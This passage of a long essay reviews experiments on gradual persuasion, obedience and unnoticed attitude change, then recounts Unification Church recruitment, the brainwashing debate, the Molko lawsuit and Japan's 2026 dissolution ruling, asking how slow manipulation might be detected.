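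This may reflect the choice of request as much as the psychology. Macmillan Learning asks what woman today would let five or six strange men search her house because of a phone call. If almost everyone refuses the large request, a small one beforehand is unlikely to change many answers. A fairer test might use modern requests that differ in size about as much as the original pair, though it would not be an exact replication. On balance, a small first request probably makes people somewhat more likely to grant a larger one for a good cause, but it is an unreliable way to persuade any particular person.

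### The same result from the opposite order

Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1975 that starting with an outrageous request can make people more likely to agree to a smaller one, an effect we wouldn't expect if people give in because each step is small. They asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Some of the students had first been asked to do regular voluntary work in a juvenile detention centre for two years. They refused, as expected, but then agreed to the zoo trip far more often than students who had received only the smaller request. This is called the door-in-the-face technique.

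Cialdini's explanation was reciprocity. When the person asking drops from two years to two hours, it looks like a concession, and the student feels obliged to make one in return.

*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication of the experiment with the same requests. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow explains that the team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost exactly the 1975 pattern. People who had refused the extreme request agreed to the zoo trip more often than people who heard only about the zoo trip, and more often than people who had first heard another request of about the same size. The second comparison supports reciprocity, because merely asking twice did not have the same effect. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing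 compliance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the study.

Feeley and colleagues at the University at Buffalo pooled earlier door-in-the-face studies and found that the technique works well for getting people to agree to a request but has only a small effect on whether they follow through.

Snyder and Cunningham's telephone survey also began with a request that people refused, but there the refusal made them less willing to agree to a later one. This is probably because the later request came from another organisation, which had made no concession for them to return. In Arizona and Cologne, the same person made both requests.

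Compliance therefore doesn't depend on gradual steps. An outsized request can affect people even though they reject it, unlike a distant opinion in the bounded-confidence model. An observer watching for gradual escalation would miss this tactic and might even find it reassuring, because the person starts by refusing a request.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Foot-in-the-door experiments usually stop after two requests. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, at Yale in the early 1960s, had up to 30. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning and asked them to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The volunteers did not know that the shocks were fake and that the man worked for Milgram. In the best-known version they could hear a recording of his pain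 and protests, and 65% of them still went to 450 volts, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% went to 450 volts overall.

Milgram's own explanation was that people under an authority stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do. The psychologist Gilbert later pointed to the small steps between shocks. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017) describes his idea as a "multiple foot-in-the-door". Someone who has given 15 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 30, and so on up the scale. Anyone who stops at 165 has to explain, at least to himself, why 150 was acceptable. The series therefore has no natural stopping place, like the dial in Quinn's self-torturer puzzle.

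Gilbert's argument could be tested by asking some people to give a 150-volt shock straight away. If just as many complied, the small steps would be unnecessary. Grzyb and Doliński have run studies of this kind, but in their 2017 paper they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated Gilbert's interpretation empirically.

Milgram's variations give some indirect evidence, and much of it counts against the small steps being the main cause of obedience. Obedience differed greatly between versions, even though the shocks rose to the same maximum in all of them. Haslam and colleagues identified eight factors behind the differences, including how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. Milgram also tried letting participants decide how to punish the learner. They could easily have worked up to 450 volts, but nobody told them to, and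 only 2.5% gave every shock.

In Milgram's experiments, embarrassment may have mattered more than the gradual increase in shocks. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis that divided Milgram's conditions by whether stopping meant an open clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of participants went to the end when stopping meant a clash, compared with 11.25% when it did not. The gradual increase could still contribute by delaying that clash, since no single step seems worth a quarrel.

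The dial marked no stopping place, but in the best-known version of the experiment, the man in the next room demanded to be let out at the tenth shock, 150 volts. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* explains that when Burger repeated the experiment decades later, he ended it at 150 volts because a high percentage of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. The participants' last good opportunity to refuse seems to have come when the victim objected in words, and a friend watching from outside could have recognised it too.

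Grzyb and Dolinski also stop their experiments at the tenth switch, for ethical reasons. In the 2017 study, 35 of 40 Polish participants pressed all ten. Of the five who refused, one stopped at the fourth switch, one at the seventh and three at the eighth. In the 2025 study, 36 of the 40 people in the usual procedure pressed all ten, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first spent time teaching the learner. The difference was not statistically significant, but those who had taught first needed more prompting to continue.

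These participants all knew how far they had gone. In the 2017 study, the experimenter gave each participant a sample 45-volt shock on the wrist and read aloud what the higher voltages could do. Milgram's dial provided a fixed baseline, and most participants continued with it in plain view.

Grzyb and Doliński think the same process helps explain how ordinary Germans came to take part in Nazi crimes. They suggest that people who had agreed to paint a star on a Jewish shop window were then easier to persuade to throw a stone through it. This is a conjecture about history, and laboratory evidence gives it little support. In an analysis of 132 results from 14,443 people, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. People who had first done something bad were instead somewhat more inclined to do something good (0.27 standard deviations). But many of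 the bad acts were mild, or participants only recalled or imagined them, and there was usually nobody in charge who kept demanding the next one. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people escalate on their own than against the idea that someone can lead them to escalate.

### Did anybody's preferences change?

All these experiments measured what people agreed to or did. That doesn't show that their preferences changed, because someone can agree to something without wanting it any more than before.

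The road-sign experiment is probably the best candidate for a case in which a small request changed what people wanted. The effect lasted two weeks and carried over to a new visitor and, for some householders, to a new subject, so it looks as though something about them had changed. If Freedman and Fraser were right, they had come to see themselves as people who help, and small acts repeated over months might strengthen that self-image. But a woman can see herself as helpful and still dislike the sign in her garden, and rates of agreement cannot show whether she came to care more about road safety. The consistency account doesn't require even a change in self-image, because people can agree to the larger request just to avoid seeming fickle.

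Door-in-the-face gives less reason to suspect that preferences shifted. If Cialdini's explanation is right, the students agreed in order to return a concession, which doesn't imply that they had come to like the idea of a day at the zoo with young delinquents.

Milgram's experiments changed behaviour the most, but may hardly have changed values. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that participants suffer considerable stress, which would be odd if the steps had taught them to find the shocks acceptable. When Milgram later asked people to divide up the responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed to the end assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. They may have been judging themselves more harshly in hindsight than they did during the experiment. Even so, they sound more like people who kept their values and acted against them under pressure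 for most of an hour than like Scott Alexander's Gandhi, who approves of each new version of himself.

A monitor that tracked only what these people valued might therefore have detected no change, even while the man in the next room was screaming. One that inferred their values from their behaviour would have wrongly recorded a new willingness to hurt strangers. To distinguish a change in values from a change in behaviour, researchers would have to record people's attitudes before the first request, since people remember their earlier attitudes poorly, and ask again weeks after the last one, when they were no longer under pressure to respond.

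## Experiments on whether people notice gradual change

Experiments can test whether people overlook slow change as easily as a badly designed detector does. In the most direct test, researchers lead two groups to the same end point, one in small steps and the other in a single jump, and compare how many people in each group object. Few researchers have run that test, and the best-known attempt is now in serious doubt. There is better evidence on whether people notice that their own views have changed.

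### Approving another person's estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to act as watchdogs. Each saw 16 photographs of a jar of pennies, one at a time, with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true value. The jar always held about $10. Half the watchdogs saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. After that, both groups saw identical estimates.

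The watchdogs had a reason to be lenient, because they earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for one they rejected. But the computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate that was this inaccurate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them an average of 50 cents in fines, a net gain of 6 cents.

Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group 24%. No step in the gradual series was much more than 4% of the jar's value, but together the steps came to 40%, and the estimates had passed the permitted 10% by round 4. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people judge a new act against similar acts they have already accepted, which makes for a moving baseline. They gave the example of an accountant who approves a client's books every year while the client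 bends the rules a little further each time.

In a second experiment, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for 12 rounds, then estimated the jar's contents themselves. They were paid only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14, and the abrupt group's was $10.23. The rising figures had apparently shifted the gradual group's own judgement more than a quarter of the way towards $14. If so, people in that group had partly lost track of how much the jar held, but many had also approved figures they didn't believe.

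None of these results is reliable enough to build on now. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed Francesca Gino on leave and asked journals to retract four of her papers over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued, and Harvard dismissed her in May 2025. The penny-jar paper was not one of the four. But six of her former co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected and held the data for her joint papers. According to Max Bazerman's entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and he never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the results.

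In February 2025 Bazerman added that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it had not confirmed the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* section of FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one failed replication of the paper, which may be the one Bazerman took part in. Neither site mentions a retraction or offers evidence that anyone tampered with this paper's data.

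The published figures have some oddities. In the first experiment, approval in the gradual group rose from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate had fallen by only one cent. The photograph in round 11 may have made the jar look emptier, since approval also rose in the abrupt group. In the second experiment, the paper reports a significance test on 200 approval decisions, but 74 people judging two estimates each make only 148. Treating the percentages as counts out of 100 gives the reported statistic, 24.10. The correct figure would be about 18, which is still very unlikely to arise by chance, so this error doesn't explain the failed replication.

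There is therefore little direct evidence that watchdogs tolerate gradual misconduct more readily than sudden misconduct. Gino and Bazerman also cited vision research by the psychologist Daniel Simons, which doesn't depend on Gino's data and found that people often fail to notice gradual changes in front of them. But failing to notice a change in a picture is different from approving a false figure, because a watchdog may see that the figure is false and approve it anyway.

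### Small steps into one's own dishonesty

Other experiments let people take the steps themselves. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied whether minor cheating leads to worse cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take 25 cents for each correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Another group could take nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 an answer in the third, and the last group could take $2.50 an answer in every round.

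The students whose pay had risen gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The comparison with the third group is the most informative, because those students had just as many earlier chances to cheat for money. Welsh and colleagues think that small thefts are easier to excuse, and that excusing one makes it easier to excuse a larger one. Each group had only about 24 students, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than double.

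The students believed that nobody could check on them, but the researchers had put matching code numbers on the worksheets and answer sheets so they could compare what each student had solved with what the student claimed. The gradual group's earnings rose along with the rate of pay, so the earnings alone would have looked innocent. In another experiment, the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat.

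*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reported the opposite pattern in four experiments. In the first, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a public contract. Some could bribe the official with a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in all the later rounds. Others could start by inviting the official to a banquet, which helped in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total.

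Students were much more likely to offer the holiday when they could do so outright, with odds 4.82 times higher according to Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. At that ratio, if one in five students offered the holiday by way of the banquet, more than half would offer it outright. The pattern held when students played for real money and against real opponents, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. The students also rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so they hadn't drifted into it without noticing. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to justify a single profitable lapse than repeated corruption.

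The two sets of results may be compatible. On the gradual route to the holiday, a student had to make two corrupt decisions and could stop after the first. In the maths experiment, everyone got the last and most profitable chance to cheat, whatever they had done before. Small steps give people more chances to stop, so they probably help a manipulator only when something pushes the target to continue, as the experimenter's prompts did in Milgram's laboratory.

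Repetition doesn't reliably make people more dishonest. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, had 76 students roll a virtual die in 20 rounds and report the first roll of each, with more money for higher numbers. When the students knew they would be paid for one randomly chosen round, lying became more common as the rounds went on. When they knew they would receive the total from all 20 rounds, lying first rose and then fell. Two earlier studies with conflicting results on whether lying escalates had also differed in how they paid people. Lying rose steadily in the one that paid for a single round, but not in the one that paid the total. In further experiments, Wu and colleagues found that lying still escalated under total pay if people were dissatisfied with what they earned. The stakes were the same in every round, so these studies don't compare small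 steps with large ones, but they do show that escalation depends on incentives as well as habit.

### Misremembering one's earlier views

People may not notice that their own opinions have changed. The classic demonstration is Goethals and Reckman's *The perception of consistency in attitudes* (1973). They surveyed American high-school students on 30 issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they brought some of the students together in groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, joined each group and argued against their shared view.

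He moved opponents of busing a long way towards supporting it and turned most supporters into opponents. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check them against the original forms. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old views as close to their new ones, and the former supporters recalled, on average, that they had been against busing all along. Most said the discussion had broadened their understanding or supported what they already thought, and none said it had changed their position.

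Wolfe and Williams found something similar 45 years later, in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). They recorded people's beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and later had them read a one-sided text. People who read a text that contradicted their beliefs were more likely to change them, and those who changed tended to recall their original beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been. This bias did not depend on how well they had understood the text.

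Neither experiment used small steps. One conversation changed the students' views, and a researcher comparing the two questionnaires would have seen an abrupt shift, but the students didn't notice it. So a manipulator may not need small steps to keep the target unaware of a change. Small steps would be more useful for keeping other people from noticing, and for avoiding the resistance people show to a view that is plainly far from their own. Both experiments measured beliefs soon after the persuasion, so they don't show that the changes lasted, which they must do to count as a preference shift.

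In these experiments, people's memory of their earlier view shifts toward their current one, so they underestimate how much they have changed. As an invented example, a man's support for a policy rises from 30 to 60 on a 100-point scale. If he recalls starting at 50, he will report a change of 10 points instead of 30. If he recalls starting at 60, he will report no change.

People can also see change that did not happen. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, studied students on a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, so they believed they had improved. A convert who expects to have changed might likewise exaggerate how lost he was before.

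People's own reports of whether they have changed are therefore weak evidence. If people who have changed are nearly as likely to say "I have always thought this" as people who haven't, that answer does little to show which group someone belongs to. Users in chatbot trials have also been unaware that the chatbots influenced them. The best evidence is a dated record made before anybody had reason to doubt the person. Goethals and Reckman had one in the first questionnaire, and without it the students' accounts would have seemed credible. An old letter or diary entry can serve the same purpose, though it usually covers fewer topics and may have been written to please its reader.

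A friend's memory might help a person notice gradual change, since the friend hasn't changed in the same way. But friends influence one another, and these experiments did not test how well people remember someone else's opinions.

### Standards that follow the examples

Even someone with perfect records has to decide what counts as a problem, and that standard can move too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), volunteers saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some volunteers, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for others that share fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

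The same thing happened when volunteers judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were ethical. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threats. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it, and when they told and paid people to be consistent. It also appeared when the blue dots became rare all at once, so the change did not have to be gradual. Levari (2022) later argued that people judge each item by where it falls among the ones they have seen recently, which would make this another moving baseline.

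When the researchers made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue. This result matters more for slow manipulation, because bad treatment usually becomes more frequent. A woman might be shocked by a sneering remark from her brother's new partner in March and hardly notice a similar one in September, after hearing dozens. The experiments lasted a single session and mostly used dots, so it is only plausible that their results extend to cases like this.

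Professional reviewers' standards can also shift, in either direction. Suppose a team reads conversations and counts those that seem manipulative. If the worst cases disappear, the team may start counting milder ones and report no progress. If cases multiply, it may stop counting the milder ones and miss part of the increase. The team could test itself by mixing old conversations, unmarked, in with new ones and comparing its verdicts on them with the original verdicts. Different verdicts on the same conversations would show that the standard had shifted.

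### Showing a slow trend as a series of yes-or-no events

Records of a slow change help only if somebody looks at them and sees the trend. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting equivalent warming trends. Some people saw a graph of temperatures over the years, and others saw whether a lake had frozen each winter. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Modelling and follow-up experiments suggest that yes-or-no data like these create an illusion of a sudden shift.

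For example, suppose a woman visits her sister in any week when her wish to do so is less than two standard deviations below its usual level. Somebody then lowers that wish by 0.1 standard deviations a week, the rate of drift in the control-chart example.

| Week | Fall in her wish to visit (standard deviations) | Chance of a visit that week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | 84% |
| 20 | 2 | 50% |
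| 30 | 3 | 16% |
| 40 | 4 | 2% |

Her wish to visit falls steadily, but most of the drop in visits comes between weeks 10 and 30. On a calendar with the visits marked, regular visits would seem to give way quite quickly to almost none. A relative looking at that calendar would probably notice the change more readily than one who had asked her each week how she felt about her sister.

Yes-or-no data are easier for people to read but contain less information. Page's cumulative rule, applied to weekly scores of her wish to visit, would raise an alarm at about week 15, when she would still be visiting in roughly two weeks out of three. The calendar also gives a misleading date, because the visits would seem to stop around week 20, months after the influence began.

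Families can often use this method with records they already have. Few people write down their opinions every week, but dated phone bills, bank statements and shared photographs can show whether someone rang home or came to a birthday before anyone was thinking about manipulation.

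## Recruitment into the Unification Church: who was moved by a staged process, and who left

In the 1970s, some parents found that they could no longer talk to a son or daughter who had joined the Unification Church. Sun Myung Moon had founded the church in Seoul in 1954, and its members regard him as the Messiah. His young converts in Europe and America (the "Moonies", a name members now dislike) gave up promising careers to sell flowers and recruit on the street, and most accepted a husband or wife whom Moon picked for them. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) recounts in *The Unification Church* that bewildered parents could think of no explanation except brainwashing. Some paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed", which meant holding them and arguing with them until they gave up the faith.

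### From a bus stop to membership

The most detailed record of the stages is the Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a ruling in a lawsuit by two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal. The court was deciding only whether their case could go to trial, so it read the evidence in the light most favourable to them. The church conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that its members had knowingly misrepresented which group they belonged to.

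Molko was 27 and had just passed the Pennsylvania bar examination. He arrived in San Francisco in January 1979, unsure what to do next, and two strangers at a bus stop invited him to dinner. Day 1 in the table is the morning after that dinner.

| When | What Molko agreed to | What members told him about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 21 January | Dinner, then a van to Boonville, a farm several hours away | It was an "international community" with no religious connection |
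| Day 2 | Staying a little longer, after asking to go back | It was the "Creative Community Project" and had no link to a religious organisation |
| Day 3 | More lectures | Its ideas came from many thinkers, including Aristotle, Jefferson and Moon |
| Day 5 | A weekend at Camp K, another retreat, after asking again to go back | Nothing new |
| Day 12 | Staying to work out his confusion | It was part of the Unification Church |
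| Next five to seven weeks | "Advanced training" at Camp K | His parents were agents of Satan |
| Early April | A gift of $6,000 and, at about that time, formal membership | The church desperately needed money for taxes |

Exercise, lectures and group discussions filled every day, and a member went with him everywhere, even to the bathroom. When he finally learned the group's name, he was angry. Members explained that people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen if they knew the name first.

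Leal, a 19-year-old student, met the recruiters while changing buses in San Francisco in June 1979. She told them she didn't want to get involved with a religious group, and they replied that their members came from different religious backgrounds. On her second day at Boonville, she asked whether they were Moonies. A director said they were a Christian group that was "keeping quiet about it for a while". She asked again after two weeks at Camp K. Her recruiters said no, but added later that evening that they did follow some of Moon's teachings. They told her the truth 22 days after the first meeting. She stayed and became a formal member about three months later.

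Most of these requests were for a few more days, and wanting to be consistent with the last yes may have made the next one easier. The truth about the group also came out gradually. But the first evening included one very large step, when Molko was in a van with none of his belongings fifteen minutes after signing a form with his name and address. Anyone expecting him the next morning would have noticed his absence, but he had only just come to the city and Leal was between buses, so nobody nearby knew how either of them normally behaved.

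Other accounts of the California camps describe similar pressure. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti reports on three days she spent at Camp K under an assumed identity. She says she expected brainwashing but instead found subtle and powerful socialisation, which influenced her even though she knew whose camp it was. When Barker did research there, members asked everyone to recount their dreams before breakfast and then explained what the dreams really meant. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit named Chris who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner. By then he was deceiving people himself, selling flowers in Berkeley for "deprived children" while the money went to Moon's bank accounts. The church had taught him "heavenly deception", a doctrine that justified such lies.

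These camps may have been unusually deceptive. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that only 18% of American members said they had joined before learning which church it was. But that figure understates the concealment, because it would not include Molko and Leal, who knew the name before they formally joined.

### How many joined, and how many stayed

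Barker, who worked at the London School of Economics, spent about two years negotiating access to the church. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

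*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) reports that of more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, 90% did not join the Unification Church, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton gives the book's figures as 10% who joined for more than a week and 4% who were still full-time members two years later.

In 1980 the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a comparable study done in the United States, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Of 104 people who started a weekend workshop, 74 left when it ended, 21 dropped out during the longer workshops that followed, and nine joined.

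At each of Galanter's two stages, about seven in ten of those still present left, though they had heard the same lectures and received the same attention as those who stayed. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and on these numbers she was right.

Supporters of the mind-control theory reply that 4% is a lot. Only about 1% of the audience at a Billy Graham rally came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and they went back to their families and jobs afterward. The comparison makes the workshops look more persuasive than they were, because people who give up a weekend to hear about a group are already more interested than people at a rally. Still, hardly anyone becomes a full-time missionary for a Korean church without meeting its recruiters, so without them, most of the 40 or so Londoners who stayed would presumably have lived quite differently.

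The drop-out figures don't show whether the workshops changed what those 40 people wanted or selected the few in 1,000 who already wanted something of the kind. A staged process can work as a filter, since everyone who dislikes a stage leaves and the recruiters can concentrate on the rest. A group that recruits this way can keep going despite losing 96 people in 100, as long as the first stage takes few resources. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the danger to someone who is still there in the third week.

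Most of the people who joined also left, so for many of them the change did not last long enough to count as a preference shift. They could still lose their savings or a couple of years of education. The turnover also misled outsiders. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because so many recruits had left.

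Barker argues that parents who paid to have their children kidnapped from the church were often trying to force a departure that would probably have happened anyway. The children frequently went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

### Who was susceptible

The members Barker studied were mostly middle-class and in their twenties, and two-thirds of those in the West were men. They were no less educated or more disturbed than other people, and she found nothing that clearly marked them out as suggestible. Many came from happy homes. They tended to share a dip in happiness and confidence, later in life than usual. She also asked people what their ideal in life had been when they first met the church. The answer that best distinguished members from non-members was that their ideal was "something", though they didn't know what.

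That last result may be biased because members answered after converting and, like the students on the study-skills course, may have remembered their earlier selves as worse than they were.

Galanter tested people during the workshops, which avoids much of this problem. Those who joined felt no closer to the group than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. Molko and Leal fit this pattern, since each was alone in a strange city and thinking about what to do next. Susceptibility seems to have depended more on a person's circumstances at the time than on personality type, so someone who would have refused an invitation in October might have accepted it in January.

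The church's religious teaching also drew a considerable number of converts, and Barker thinks outsiders often overlooked its appeal. Converts who knew whose doctrine it was and came to believe it after thinking about it were persuaded openly, however odd the doctrine looked to their parents.

### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The idea that such groups brainwash people began with research on prisoners. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people whom the Chinese Communists had put through "thought reform", a programme of confession, group criticism and political study. His 1961 book described the features of these programmes, including control over all communication and a demand for constant confession. Edgar Schein studied prisoners of the Chinese in the same period and called the process coercive persuasion. Even though guards could stop them from leaving, few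 of Lifton's Western subjects kept their new beliefs for long after release.

The psychologist Margaret Singer applied these ideas to groups that people were free to leave. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* (1986), which she wrote with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, describes programmes that first change someone's view of the world and then secure obedience through monitoring by peers and social or material penalties. Singer later listed the conditions under which thought reform works, one of which was that people do not notice others changing them a step at a time. She examined Molko and Leal and declared that the church's methods had left them unable to use their own judgement when they finally learned its name.

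In *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, Richardson calls theories like Singer's "second generation" and objects to applying findings about prisoners to people who were never physically coerced. Supporters of these theories answer that affection and guilt can coerce more effectively than force. But affection and guilt also hold families and ordinary congregations together, so the theories need a way to tell coercion from everyday influence. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a report on the subject by a task force that Singer chaired, saying it lacked scientific rigour.

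Barker thought both complete outside control and completely free choice were unlikely, and placed the truth "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole". She didn't rule out more extreme cases. In 2013, after interviewing a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber, she wrote that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible degree.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower theory. He used the term brainwashing mainly for what makes committed members feel unable to leave, so low recruitment figures did not count against his theory. His chief opponent was the psychologist Dick Anthony. Kent and Lindquist (2020) review their exchange in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* and argue that sociologists share no accepted set of theories, so political and ideological values can influence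 how they respond to one another's work.

Much of the dispute is about the strongest version of the claim, which Barker's figures refute. They don't rule out the weaker claim that concealment, exhaustion and constant company make an unsettled person more likely to join. Her own book describes most of these tactics. In Sexton's summary of it, members smothered a guest with false affection, gave him no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. Sexton says every salesman uses these methods on a smaller scale. Hiding the group's name was manipulation in any case, because it hid the purpose of the invitation.

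### Did converts "snap"?

In 1978 the American writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman published *Snapping*, which drew on interviews with former members of religious and therapy groups. They argued that conversion appears as a sudden, drastic change of personality, often after one overwhelming experience. If so, a family would only have to watch for an abrupt change to detect a conversion to a cult.

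Neither Molko's story nor Leal's has such a moment. Molko asked to leave on day 2 and again on day 5, was confused and angry on day 12, and some weeks later refused to go home with his parents. Leal was still asking suspicious questions after two weeks. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who observed one of the church's first American groups in the early 1960s, also described conversion as a sequence, in which people at a turning point in their lives made friends among the members while their other ties were weak or fading.

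The same change can look gradual or sudden depending on how often someone looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruit's commitment rises steadily from 0 to 80 on a 100-point scale over ten weeks. A friend who sees him every week and notices only changes of more than 10 points will miss it, because he changes by only 8 points between visits. Parents who visit after five weeks will see a change of 40 points. Molko's parents flew in about five weeks after the dinner. Unlike the people around him, they could compare him with how he was before, and they were worried enough to travel across the country. Their visit didn't help, because members were present whenever they met him and had already taught him to distrust his parents, the people most likely to notice the change.

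Former members may also remember the change as more sudden than it was. Someone who now rejects the church may attribute that view to his earlier self and remember resisting until something overcame him. Deprogramming would encourage that memory, since it presented the conversion as something the group had done to him. Some conversions probably were sudden, but interviews with former members can't show how many.

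The most abrupt change in Molko's case was his departure. He had been in the church for months, and he left after three days with deprogrammers, who had seized him as he came out of the California bar examination. A detector that looks for abrupt shifts could have flagged his departure after missing his recruitment.

### *Molko*: fraud at the first step

Molko and Leal sued for fraud, among other things. Under California law they had to show that the church had knowingly misled them in order to influence them, that they had justifiably relied on what it told them, and that they had suffered harm as a result. The church disputed only the reliance. It argued that both knew its name when they formally joined, so the truth had "cured" the earlier lie.

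They replied that by then they could no longer decide freely. They said the lie had drawn them into a setting where members influenced their judgement, without their knowledge or consent, until learning the truth made no difference. Scott Alexander's Gandhi has the same problem at the sixth pill, because the first five have already changed the values he uses to decide.

The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports that the justices ruled six to one that the case could go to trial. The court left the question of whether brainwashing exists to a jury because respected experts disagreed. The jury would have to decide whether the forms that the two had signed before going to Boonville revealed the church's identity, and whether coercive persuasion had left them unable to respond independently once they knew it.

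The harder problem was religious freedom. American courts may not judge whether a faith is true, and the lower court thought that examining the conversions would require this. The Supreme Court of California separated belief, which the constitution protects absolutely, from conduct. The lawsuit concerned the church's practice of concealing its name to bring outsiders into a highly structured environment. Nobody was challenging Moon's teachings or disputing that the two converts had sincerely believed them. The court observed that a novice who enters a monastery also submits to strong influence, but does so knowingly.

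The court also compared fraud suits with other remedies. Criminalizing brainwashing could put church members in prison, and letting families forcibly deprogramme members would directly attack the members' beliefs. Even a duty to explain the religion fully to every newcomer would burden a church more than liability for lying. The court allowed Molko to seek the return of his $6,000 but rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. She had been physically free to leave but stayed because she feared her family would be damned, and the court held that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

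This approach is useful for stopping slow manipulation because much of the evidence comes from the beginning of recruitment. An investigator can start with what the strangers at the bus stop told Molko when he asked whether they were religious, and doesn't have to find the week in which his values changed. A jury would still have to consider how the weeks at the camps affected him. The approach also doesn't protect people from a group that gives its name at first contact and then runs the same programme.

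### Repeated pressure in Japan and France

The Japanese authorities pursued the church over money, and the courts examined a pattern spanning many years. On 22 June 2026 Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the church's last appeal against an order dissolving it, which the Tokyo High Court had upheld in March. Kobe Shimbun's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却* (2026) reports that the court called dissolution necessary and unavoidable, even considering its effect on believers, and that the liquidation will continue so that people who lost large donations can be compensated. Members may still worship, but the church loses its legal status as a religious corporation.

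According to CNA's *前統一教會高額捐款勸募嚴重損害公共利益 日本最高法院判決解散* (2026), Japan's Supreme Court found that the church had solicited large donations in an organised way for many years, that this had seriously harmed the public interest, and that dissolving the church did not violate religious freedom. Seoul Shinmun's *日 대법원, 옛 통일교 해산명령 확정…“불법 헌금 권유로 다수에게 피해* (2026) reports that the judges also saw no other effective remedy for the financial and mental harm to a large number of people.

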